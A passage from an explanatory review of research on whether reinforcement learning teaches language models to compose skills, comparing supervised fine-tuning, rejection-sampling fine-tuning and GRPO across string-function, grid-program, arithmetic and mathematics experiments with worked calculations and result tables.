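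Sequence length alone is an unlikely cause, because the models had seen much longer random walks in pretraining. The choice of training routes made a large difference. When routes of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the training data, accuracy on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90%, though this put 30 steps within the training range. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, and routes of 80 steps made the results worse.

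Other remedies did not remove the decline. Reinforcement learning never beat the best supervised model. Sampling ten routes and keeping the shortest raised scores, but scores still fell with length. Because the models always had to answer directly, these results don't show what a model could do if it worked out the route in writing first.

### Planning ahead in language models

Language models with ordinary next-token training sometimes plan ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". It represented "rabbit" internally before writing any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote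 a line that led up to "green". The model therefore used the planned word to choose the words before it.

This is direct evidence that next-token training can produce lookahead. But the model only had to choose one later word and write towards it, while the star-graph task requires a chain of look-ups, each depending on the last.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests that harder kind of planning by giving pretrained models star graphs and asking only for the first node, with no written reasoning. Even the frontier models could plan only a few steps ahead. Greater scale helped the models handle more arms, but helped less with longer arms. These results are consistent with the seven-billion-weight LLaMA's success on the path-finding task of Ye and colleagues, since the longest search in that task was short.

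### Searching first and answering afterwards

The order of the final answer matters much less if the model can write a draft first. On the star, it could draft the route backwards as 29, 17, 80, 64 and then copy it in the right order. Frydenlund confirmed that this is trivial to learn when the training examples include the backward draft. In another version, the model could list the nodes of the arm in any order before answering. Listing them backwards would have made the task easy, but the small models did not learn to do this. Being able to write a draft is therefore not enough if training doesn't lead the model to a useful order.

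Writing out the search does not make it easy to learn either. When Saparov and colleagues trained networks to predict each step of a depth-first search, three layers were enough for every graph size they tested. But larger graphs still took more training, and larger networks did not solve the problem.

The benefit is clearer in other experiments. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), models that answered directly learned to recognise relations up to five steps long but rejected almost every longer true relation. Models that wrote out their reasoning continued to succeed. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested navigation on small maps. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell to nearly zero on routes of more than nine steps, which were rare in training. Describing the map in words first did not prevent this, but other reasoning formats helped greatly.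 GPT-5.2, a much larger model, showed the same contrast between answering with and without reasoning on Tomlinson and colleagues' path problem.

A model that writes out its reasoning can still rely on shortcuts. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that a model that can see its whole chain of thought may base its next step on irrelevant clues, such as the length of the text, the number of unfinished sub-problems or a value that happens to appear elsewhere. A rule based on such clues can fit every training problem and then fail on deeper ones. The alternative is to show the model only its current sub-problem, which may be identical to one from training even when the whole problem is larger than any it was trained on.

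## What does reinforcement learning teach about composition that supervised training misses?

A model that can write out its steps still has to learn which steps to write. Reinforcement learning can teach this, as a single GRPO update shows.

Suppose g collapses repeated letters, f puts marks around each letter, and a model makes four attempts at f(g(aab)). A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

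| What the model does | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies g, then f | «a»«b» | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Leaves out g | «a»«a»«b» | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Leaves out f | ab | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Applies g, then marks only the first letter | «a»b | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts it from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the four rewards, 0.43, to get each attempt's advantage. The update then raises the probability of every token in the correct attempt and lowers the probability of every token in the other three, in proportion to the advantage. If three attempts had been right, each would have had an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

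The last attempt in the table applied g correctly, but the update lowers the probability of that step along with that of the mistake that followed. The correct attempt pushes the same step up three times as strongly, so the step becomes more likely overall. Leaving out g occurs only in a failed attempt, so it becomes less likely.

RFT would train only on the first attempt, and SFT on a solution from another source. Both methods make other answers less likely, because probabilities must sum to 1, but neither uses this model's tendency to leave out g.

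### Functions that training never combined

Yuan and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether this difference matters for composition. In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned the 25 string functions one at a time from about 116,000 of its own correct solutions. In the second stage, they trained the model on problems from one group of functions and tested it on problems from the remaining functions. The model had seen the test functions only on their own, just as models trained on SCAN's new-verb split see "jump" only on its own.

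The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and its reward depended only on the final string. The training algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 16 attempts at each problem. The table shows accuracy on test problems after each of three versions of the second stage.

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
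| RFT on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% | – |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% | About 15% |

Only reinforcement learning (RL) on pairs of functions produced a model that could usually combine two functions it had never seen combined. After RL on single functions, the model scored far below the 81% on pairs expected if errors on the two functions were independent. The RFT model trained on the same pair problems as the successful model but still failed on most new pairs.

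Even this model did worse on deeper problems than independent errors would predict. Its 64% accuracy on pairs implies 80% per function, which would give 51% for three functions and 41% for four. String length may explain part of the difference. The original inputs had three to ten letters, but some functions double a string or put brackets around every letter, so the later functions in a deep nest often receive much longer strings than the model was trained on.

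Yuan and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort answers to three-function problems by type of error. After the first stage, the model ignored the composition entirely in more than half of the answers, for example by working out only one function, and misread how the functions were nested in more than 35%. Further RFT on pairs or RL on single functions hardly changed these proportions. After RL on pairs, the model never ignored the composition, and the most common failure, at 55%, was a mistake in applying a single function. The low scores on pairs had therefore come mostly from not attempting the composition.

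On five-function problems, the model trained with RL on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 percentage points when each had one attempt per problem, and by about 25 points when each had 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the gap shrank as the number of attempts grew. If RL had only made the starting model's existing solutions more reliable, the gap should have shrunk on the five-function problems too.

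Some of what the model learned carried over to Countdown. Another copy of the model, which learned basic Countdown skills as well as the string functions in the first stage, solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL on single functions and pairs raised it to 35%, although neither included any Countdown. A model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely, however much it had practised string pairs.

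It isn't clear what transferred. Countdown requires searching for the right expression, so the model may have learned a general ability to work through several steps. The benefit was also limited, as the model scored only about 6% on four-number puzzles. Park and colleagues' small models, which were trained on Countdown itself, averaged 68% or more on puzzles of that size.

### Which skills have to come first

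In the string experiment, the model learned every function before it practised combining them. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, asked whether this order is necessary. Their questions combine facts from the prompt with facts the model has to remember. For example, the prompt might state that Amina Khan is the new chief editor of a magazine, and the question might ask what the chief editor's business partner does for a living. The model has to find Khan in the prompt, then remember who her partner is and what he does. The people are invented, so the model can't have learned the answers in pretraining.

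The questions chain two to five facts, and the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, writes the facts down before it answers. Cheng and colleagues tested three levels of novelty:

- **Familiar sequence.** Training included the same sequence of relations, such as business partner and then occupation, but for other people.
- **New sequence.** Training questions included each relation, but not in this sequence.
- **New relation.** At least one relation appeared in no training question.

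| Training | Familiar sequence | New sequence | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| SFT on combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| SFT on the separate skills, then RL on combined questions | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| SFT on both kinds of question together | 80% | 63% | 43% |

The separate skills are answering from memory and answering from the prompt. After SFT on combined questions, the model scored 90% on familiar sequences but only 18% on new relations. Another table in the paper gives 7.8% for what appears to be the same test. Cheng and colleagues conclude that supervised training leads to memorisation, while RL can combine separate skills into new ones.

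This conclusion needs qualifying, because the SFT model's collapse was specific to unfamiliar relations. On new sequences of known relations, which test recombination, it still got 76% right, more than the RL model. That doesn't establish that SFT is better, since the SFT model had seen far more combined questions, about 181,000 compared with 12,800.

The starting point for RL made a similar difference. Over three runs each, RL reached 66% on new sequences when it followed SFT on separate skills and 67% when it followed SFT on combined questions. On new relations, the scores were 49% and 32% respectively. With a small Llama model, starting from separate skills gave worse results on new sequences (59% against 72%) but better results on new relations (37% against 17%). Learning the skills separately seems to help a model use relations it has never practised in questions, but not necessarily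 to recombine familiar ones.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, seem to contradict the idea that a model must first learn each skill separately. They used the same Llama model as the earlier experiment and 24 of its string functions, but their supervised training used only written solutions to three-function problems. RL on three-function problems then raised accuracy on single functions by 44 percentage points, although neither stage included a single-function problem. Models also generalised better after supervised training on combined problems than after supervised training on single functions.

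The two results are compatible if the supervised data only need to contain every skill in some usable form. A written solution to f(g(h(x))) includes the result of each function, so a model can learn all three from it. When Kong and colleagues left four functions out of the supervised data, accuracy after RL on new three-function combinations fell from 55% to 36%, even though the RL problems used all the functions.

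Their experiments also confirm that RL training has to include composition. All the models in this comparison started with the same SFT on three-function problems and were tested on new combinations of four functions.

| Training after SFT | Accuracy on four functions |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| RL on single functions | 14.8% |
| RL on three-function problems | 42.6% |

In another experiment, Kong and colleagues removed eight functions from the RL problems, and accuracy on problems with those functions fell. Adding the functions back on their own did little for deeper problems, while adding them back inside combinations restored much of the lost accuracy. Yuan and colleagues showed that a model can compose functions it has never practised composing, but it apparently does this less well than with functions it has practised in combinations.

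Supervised training on pairs and three-function problems led to the same kind of memorisation as in older networks, such as those trained on PCFG SET, which seemed to have learned "reverse echo" as a single operation. The model got 91% of familiar pairs right but only 30% of new ones. After RL, it got 99% and 67% right, respectively. RL also raised accuracy on new three-function combinations from 22% to 55%.

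RL generalised best when its problems used different combinations from the supervised data, and worst when the supervised data already covered all of them. The GRPO calculation suggests this is because a model that has memorised a combination succeeds on nearly every attempt, so RL often has no failures to compare with the successes.

### Own attempts, including the wrong ones

One explanation for RL's advantage is that the model learns from its own attempts. A set of worked solutions usually shows one way of solving each problem, so steps that always appear together are hard to distinguish from one long step. Kong and colleagues prove that if two accounts of a task agree on the solutions shown but differ on the ones left out, no amount of such data will be enough to tell which is correct. When a model samples many attempts, it also produces variations, and the reward shows which ones work.

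Suppose a model writes down the intermediate string in 10% of its attempts. It succeeds in half of those, but in only 10% of the others. Its overall success rate is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14

and 0.05 / 0.14, or 36%, of its successes contain the intermediate string. Training on successful attempts can therefore make this useful habit much more common, provided that the model already shows it occasionally and that it improves the chance of success.

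This explains why a model's own attempts can be better training material than a fixed set of solutions. But it doesn't explain why RL did better than RFT, because RFT also trains on the model's own successful attempts. The most obvious remaining difference is that RL also learns from failed attempts.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied this difference in a puzzle where a program can check every step. The puzzle has rules for replacing a group of letters with a single letter. If ae can become c, and bc can become a, then bae can become bc and then a. They first trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on random chains of legal moves in both directions. They then trained it with either GRPO or RFT to reduce strings to a target letter.

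The model was limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one move at a time. To solve them, it had to combine moves, for instance by replacing "bae" directly with "a". The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so the model could also get it by taking an illegal shortcut.

RFT improved faster at first but then levelled off, while RL continued to improve. Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 test problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could reliably solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. RL first made single moves more reliable, and combined moves became more common than single moves only after about 12,500 training iterations.

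RFT and RL both produced plenty of shortcuts. Most of those from RFT were illegal, while a growing share of those from RL were legal, and the model reused these in other problems. RL's advantage therefore came from being better at keeping the shortcuts that work, rather than from trying more things.

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Suppose a model makes G attempts at a problem and n of them succeed. If a certain move occurs in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, GRPO makes the move more or less likely according to the sign of

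k⁺ / n − k⁻ / (G − n)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. An illegal shortcut appears in one success and five failures. The fraction of successes containing it minus the fraction of failures containing it is 1/2 − 5/6 = −1/3, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. RFT keeps only the two successes, so the model trains on the shortcut in one of them. For a legal combined move that appears in both successes and two of the failures, the difference is 1 − 2/6 = +2/3, so GRPO makes it more likely.

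The same process could explain why RFT on string pairs left the model ignoring the composition. Some of the functions leave many strings unchanged. One removes everything except letters, and another removes the last character only if the length is odd. A model that leaves out such a function can still give the right answer, and RFT then trains it to leave functions out. RL also rewards leaving a function out in those cases, but penalises it in the many problems where it leads to a wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

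Failures do not give RL a different goal from RFT. A failed attempt has a reward of zero, so it contributes nothing to the average reward, and the direction that increases the average reward fastest is

P(success) × (the average direction that makes successful attempts more likely)

With unlimited fresh attempts and very small updates, RFT would move the network in this direction too. In practice, each update uses only a few attempts, so RFT repeatedly trains the network to copy any accidental features of the successful ones. RL also compares successes with failures, which helps filter those features out.

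This comparison isolates the effect of failures fairly well, since both methods used the same problems, optimiser, batch size and number of attempts. But it comes from one small network trained on an artificial task. Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, starting from a model that had learned to remove one gate at a time. On problems that required combined steps, the model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts on each problem. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts on each.

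Some of the combined steps generalised to new expressions. The RL problems required the model to simplify "X exclusive-or (Y exclusive-or Y)", which equals X because the part in brackets is always false. The model also correctly simplified "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" in seven of nine test circuits, although no training problem had required this. In 11 opportunities, it never simplified "(X and Y) or X" to X, a step with a different structure. The experiment compared GRPO only with the starting model, so it doesn't show whether RFT would have learned the same steps.

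Pretraining also mattered. In the letter puzzle, the network learned combined moves during RL only if its pretraining had included many reductions in a row. A control network pretrained on about as many reductions, but with more of them in isolation, used combined moves much less. RL seems to have assembled short sequences that the network could already produce into longer procedures.

### Rewarding the whole answer

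RL may also help because it scores the complete answer. With teacher forcing, a model can get credit for most of a SCAN answer even if the structure is wrong. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested whether rewarding the whole answer helps on established language benchmarks. They compared SFT with GRPO started from a supervised model, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The benchmarks included GeoQuery, in which a model translates geography questions into database queries.

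| Test | Llama, SFT | Llama, RL | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
| CFQ, hardest splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

RL helped in every case, but the gains were much smaller than with string functions. The largest gains were on SCAN's length split, mostly for answers only slightly longer than those in training. Fu and Liu also tried giving partial credit for the right words and the right overall structure. This raised Llama's score on the length split to 23.4% but slightly lowered Qwen's. It made little difference elsewhere, so a simple reward for a correct answer was usually enough.

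RL's advantage disappeared with more attempts. On SCAN's length split, Llama got 11.0% right on the first attempt after SFT and 18.6% after RL, in a separate evaluation. With ten attempts, both versions reached 23.8%. RL had made the model more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt but had not enabled it to solve many new problems. The supervised models' wrong answers also contained more three-token sequences that were common in training, which suggests that SFT had led them to copy familiar fragments.

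These results may differ from those on the string functions because the models here output only an answer, such as a sequence of SCAN actions, while the string model wrote out its reasoning. RL could therefore teach the string model to stop ignoring a function and to work through the nested functions step by step. When a model writes no steps, RL has no written procedure to improve. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same benchmarks with and without written reasoning.

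Rewarding the whole answer may help RL do better than SFT, but it can't explain the difference between RL and RFT, because RFT also checks the complete answer before accepting an attempt.

### Stronger supervised training

RFT's poor results on string pairs are weak evidence about supervised training in general, because RFT can learn only from problems the model already solves. A model that ignores the composition in most of its attempts will have few successes, and many of those may come from easy pairs. A program could have written a correct solution for every pair, including the intermediate string, but Yuan and colleagues did not compare RL with training on such solutions.

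The two methods differed in more than their use of failures. RL generated new attempts for every update, while RFT trained on a large set of solutions before generating the next set. RFT's learning rate was also 20 times as high. Some of the gap could come from RFT training on outdated attempts or using less suitable settings.

Supervised methods can also be more selective than standard RFT. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that RFT treats every action in a successful attempt as equally valid, and filters out individual steps instead. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trains on incorrect reasoning and reports better generalisation outside the training domain. Neither method tests nested composition, but they show that filtering out bad steps and learning from failures don't require RL.

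Cheng and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence that how supervised training is done matters. When they taught the separate skills first and then continued SFT on 12,800 combined questions, the model correctly answered less than half as many questions with new relations as it did after RL on the same 12,800. When they mixed all the supervised data together, it got 43% right, compared with 51% for RL. The mixture may have contained more combined questions, but mixing could also have kept the model from losing the separate skills while it learned to combine them. Cheng and colleagues consider such a mixture unrealistic because combined examples are hard to collect. RL has a practical advantage here because it needs only problems and a way to check the answers.

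RL also depends on occasional success. If every attempt at a composite problem fails, every advantage is zero. This may partly explain why, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), GRPO produced almost no two-step solutions after supervised training on single steps alone.

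## When does reinforcement learning fail to produce new compositions?

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, by Ellen Ma and Nikhil Anand, is the most detailed study of a case where reinforcement learning failed to teach composition. The main model it tests, Qwen3-8B, has to work out a small program from examples of what it does to coloured grids.

Each task shows three grids before and after the change. The model writes a program from a set of 119 operations, and the program must also give the right result for 22 grids that the prompt doesn't show. One possible program is

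hupscale(rot90(I), width(I))

The program rotates the input grid I by 90 degrees, then stretches it sideways by a factor equal to the input's width. Its depth is 2 because the stretch uses the results of the rotation and the width measurement. The tasks have depths from 1 to 5. Qwen3-8B could not write these programs before its training, so earlier practice doesn't explain what it learned.

Here the model has to work out which operations to use, whereas in the string experiments of Yuan and colleagues the question named the functions and the model only had to carry them out. There are 119 × 119 = 14,161 ordered pairs of operations, although in many of them the second operation can't be applied to the result of the first.

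### Problems that only look composite

A program can contain two operations without needing both. Here is a grid that one operation flips top to bottom and another then flips left to right:

```
1 2    top to bottom    3 4    left to right    4 3
3 4    ───────────→     1 2    ───────────→     2 1
```

A single operation in the language, turning the grid by 180 degrees, gives the same result, so Ma and Anand call the program reducible. A program that rotates a grid and recolours it is irreducible because no single operation does both.

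The examples in the prompt can also fail to show that a composition is needed. Suppose a program flips a grid and then turns red cells blue. If all three example grids are symmetric, the flip changes nothing, and recolouring alone explains every example. The program is irreducible, but the examples give a model no reason to include the flip. To prevent this, Ma and Anand ran each program on 29 varied grids and selected the three that ruled out the most single-step programs.

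They then trained Qwen3-8B with supervised fine-tuning on 450 single-step programs and 100 two-step programs, and varied only the kind of two-step program. The table shows pass@64 on 500 new two-step tasks, all irreducible.

| | Examples that rule out single steps | Examples without this check |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible programs | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Reducible programs | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Two-step programs were almost useless as training data unless they needed both steps, and good examples nearly tripled their value. The 18.3% average excludes one of the seven runs, in which training went badly. Including it lowers the average to 16.4%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

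Mixing the two kinds of program gave intermediate results. Pass@64 fell to 13.4% when reducible programs replaced a quarter of the irreducible ones, and to 10.6% when they replaced half. Increasing the number of irreducible programs to 250 raised pass@64 to 33.6%. Even a larger model, a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, reached only 2.2% after training on 100 random two-step programs, compared with 25.4% after training on irreducible ones.

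The same distinction seems to matter in ordinary language, though less. HotpotQA's questions are meant to require facts from two passages, but some can be answered from one. Ma and Anand trained Qwen3-4B on 500 questions of one kind or the other, then tested it on new questions that needed both passages. It scored 0.791 after training on questions that needed both and 0.752 after training on questions that needed one, where 1 means every answer matches the correct words. Training on an ordinary single-passage dataset gave 0.733. Ma and Anand sorted the questions by counting shared words, so some are probably in the wrong group.

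### Little transfer to greater depth

Learning two-step programs hardly helped the model with three-step ones. After training on 250 two-step programs alone, it reached 25.8% pass@64 on two-step tasks and 2.2% on three-step tasks. Training on 250 three-step programs alone did no better on three-step tasks (2.2%) and reached 6.0% on two-step tasks, so the model also needed practice with the shallower programs that deeper ones contain.

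The next table shows Ma and Anand's results after they added three-step programs to the original mixture of 450 single-step and 100 two-step programs. The four-step figures are averages over three runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Three-step programs added | Two-step tasks | Three-step tasks | Four-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 250 | 24.4% | 9.2% | 2.3% |
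| 500 | 28.2% | 10.6% | 2.1% |

Training on three-step programs improved performance on two-step and three-step programs, but the benefit on four-step programs was small and stopped growing. All these models learned from correct programs, so reinforcement learning might still reach greater depths by letting a model try combinations for itself.

### Why all-wrong attempts teach nothing

Ma and Anand applied GRPO to models that had learned only single-step programs. Pass@64 on two-step tasks never rose above 1%. One smaller model seemed to improve, but every two-step task it solved also had a single-step solution.

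GRPO measures each reward against the group's average, so if all 64 attempts earn 0, the rewards produce no update. A program with the right outer operation and a single mistake inside it earns the same 0 as a nonsense program, so GRPO does not favour it. Many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. This penalty still has an effect when all attempts fail, but it carries no information about the task.

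The chance of an uninformative group depends on how often the model succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all 64 fail with probability

(1 − p)⁶⁴

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that 64 attempts all fail is about 0.1% for p = 10%, 53% for p = 1%, and 94% for p = 0.1%. Ma and Anand sampled 512 programs from the single-step model for each of 500 two-step tasks, and none of the 256,000 programs was correct.

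The GRPO runs are weak evidence on their own. There were only four, and three had other problems: a learning rate that was too low, a penalty that was too strong, and a model that forgot its single-step skills. Only one run clearly improved single-step performance. The 256,000 failures are stronger evidence because they suggest that GRPO would have had almost nothing to learn from even with better settings.

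*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found the same obstacle with strings at depth 4. Without preparation, RL left accuracy below 3%. After supervised training on compositions, accuracy was about 40%, and RL raised it to about 50%. In an easier version, where no function changed the length of the string, RL raised accuracy from 48% to 61%. The unprepared model failed even when trained on twice as many tokens.

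### Reinforcement learning after composition

In the grid tasks, GRPO brought little benefit even when it started from a model that sometimes succeeded, which should give it more to learn from. Ma and Anand started from the model trained on 100 irreducible two-step programs, which solved about 20% of two-step tasks within 64 attempts. GRPO raised this by 2.1 percentage points. With 512 attempts, the difference between the models with and without GRPO was no longer detectable. When they started from a better model, trained on 250 two-step programs, GRPO brought no detectable improvement at any number of attempts.

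The model also became more confident in its mistakes during GRPO. The average probability per token rose from about 0.88 to 0.90 for correct programs and from 0.70 to 0.75 for incorrect ones. Ma and Anand attribute this to how rarely the model succeeded, since fewer than 2% of attempts at two-step tasks were correct.

They next trained the same starting model with GRPO on three-step tasks only. At most one in 2,048 attempts succeeded, so at least 31 of every 32 groups contained no success. Pass@64 on three-step tasks went from 1.0% to 1.2%. It was 9.2% after supervised training that included 250 three-step programs.

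Scarce rewards can't be the whole explanation, however. In another run, an incorrect program earned a reward of 0.3 if part of it correctly reproduced an intermediate result. The model learned to produce such parts more often, in 36% of attempts rather than 18%, but it did not solve detectably more tasks.

Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. GRPO raised its pass@64 on two-step tasks from 22.7% to 25.4%, with no clear gain at greater depths. The experiments cover models with 4 to 32 billion weights and only two RL algorithms, GRPO and the older PPO, so they don't show that RL fails on such tasks in general.

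### New answers or more frequent old ones?

The shrinking advantage at 512 attempts bears on a wider dispute. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL mostly re-weights answers a model could already produce. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

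The table shows this for Qwen2.5-7B on difficult mathematics problems from outside its training set.

| GRPO training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A model can become more reliable while solving fewer problems. Suppose it solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%, but its pass@256, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

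Yue and colleagues supported their argument in two further ways. On a set of 30 competition problems, the original model solved 23 given enough attempts, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. They also measured the probability the original model assigned to the trained model's answers, and found that these resembled answers it was already likely to write. This second test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

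Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, because a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's solutions to the hardest competition problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six clear cases. Lack of variety in the trained model's answers also didn't fully explain the gap in pass@k, because making its sampling as random as the original model's narrowed the gap only slightly.

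By contrast, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions did better than the original Qwen model, however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that supervised training can add new ways of reasoning, while the RL methods they tested stayed within the limits of the original model.

One of Ma and Anand's exploratory runs fits this description closely. It applied GRPO to two-step tasks only, so it was the most similar of their runs to the string experiments. Success on a single attempt rose from 2% to 11%, while pass@64 fell from 24% to 18%.

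But Yuan and colleagues, who designed their string experiments partly to answer this pessimistic view, found instead that RL's lead on five-function problems grew with the number of attempts.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. If a solution takes five choices and a model makes each correctly 10% of the time, only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. The model can technically produce the solution, but 256 attempts will almost always miss it. If RL then makes the whole sequence reliable, one could call this either re-weighting or a new skill. Pass@k can't settle which description is better, but it does show whether the model could find the solution in a practical number of attempts before RL.

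### What pretraining leaves for RL to learn

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that they tested RL on tasks where the original models already succeeded. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) make this argument in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* and test it with models whose entire training they controlled. The models had 100 million weights and learned from artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

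They then applied GRPO to problems of various sizes. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved success on a single attempt but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on these problems and on those with 15 to 20 operations. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which the model almost never solved, did not produce such gains.

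Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence". They counted operations but did not measure depth separately, so their results are clearer evidence about longer problems than about deeper nesting.

The reply explains some of Yue and colleagues' results better than others. On MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B already reached 96.2% pass@256, which left almost no room for improvement. But on the harder problems in the table above, it failed on about 31% even with 256 attempts, and RL did not reduce that number. Those problems may have been too hard rather than too easy. RL training used eight attempts per problem, so if the model solved a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts would fail 92% of the time.

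Zhang and colleagues also tested how much a model must know before RL. In pretraining, problems set in one kind of story had up to 20 operations, while those set in another kind had only two. RL then used both kinds equally, with problems of all sizes. When the second kind made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, RL did not teach the model to solve larger problems of that kind. With 1%, the model learned to solve them even at 20 operations.

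Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation between further supervised training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Spending most of it on supervised training worked best for problems in that range, while spending most of it on RL worked best for problems with 15 to 20 operations.

### When supervised data contain no composition

The clearest conflict with the string experiments comes from Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman's *Select and Improve* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, where results wrap around after 10 and arbitrary symbols replace the digits. A composite problem has several parts, each of which uses the answer to the one before. For example, part 1 might ask which number gives 5 when multiplied by 5 (the answer is 1). Part 2 might then ask which number gives 1 when added to that answer (the answer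 is 0).

One model was trained on supervised data that included two-part problems, and the other on data that contained only separate problems. Both then practised problems with three to five parts through GRPO. The model that had seen two-part problems improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, although it had learned the separate skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is "in tension with" the string results, where the first stage of training contained no compositions.

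Yuan and colleagues began RL with pairs of functions, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from separate problems to chains of at least three. If RL had included two-part problems, Krishnamurthy's model might have solved some of them and built on those successes, but nobody has tested this by adding such problems to the RL stage alone.

A complete lack of reward is a less likely explanation here than in the grid tasks, because a random guess among the 11 possible answers is right 9% of the time. If the model gave random valid answers, about 53% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. But GRPO would then reward lucky guesses, and the model would learn nothing from them about passing a result from one part to the next.

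Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar limit with solution methods. Some of their problems were easier to solve forwards from the starting number, others backwards from the result. A model that had learned only one method levelled off at 50% to 60% after RL on problems with six to nine steps, and never discovered the other method. A model that had learned both reached at least 95%, because RL taught it which method suited which problem.

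RL on harder problems did improve the model's use of a method it already knew. Before RL, the backward-only model solved 39% of the six-to-nine-step problems that suited it. RL on problems with two to five steps lowered this to 26%, and RL on problems with six to nine steps raised it to 96%.

### When RL rewards only separate skills

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on pairs of mathematical skills, but never on problems that needed both. The model improved greatly at some single skills, with accuracy on one type of geometry problem rising by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. On problems that combined skills, most gains were about 6 points or less.

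RL did not help at all when a problem combined finding the greatest common divisor of two integers with finding the roots of a polynomial. One test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of these polynomials:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x³ − 1)(x² + 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² − 4)(x² + 1)

The answer is x² + 1. The training problems required finding real roots, but x² + 1 has none, so a model that looked for shared real roots would miss it. The problem needs an idea that neither skill supplies, so feeding the output of one skill into the other, as in f(g(x)), is not enough. The designers intentionally made their test harder than that kind of composition.

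Two combinations were exceptions, improving by 7.5 and 15 points. These gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced either skill with a related one. The researchers suggest that RL can help when two skills are conceptually close enough.

These results don't show that RL on composite problems would fail, because the training never rewarded a combined solution. They are consistent with the string experiments, where RL on single functions did little to improve performance on pairs. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on composed tasks carries over to the individual skills, but that practising those skills alone may not be enough for composed tasks.

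### Four conditions that may explain the disagreement

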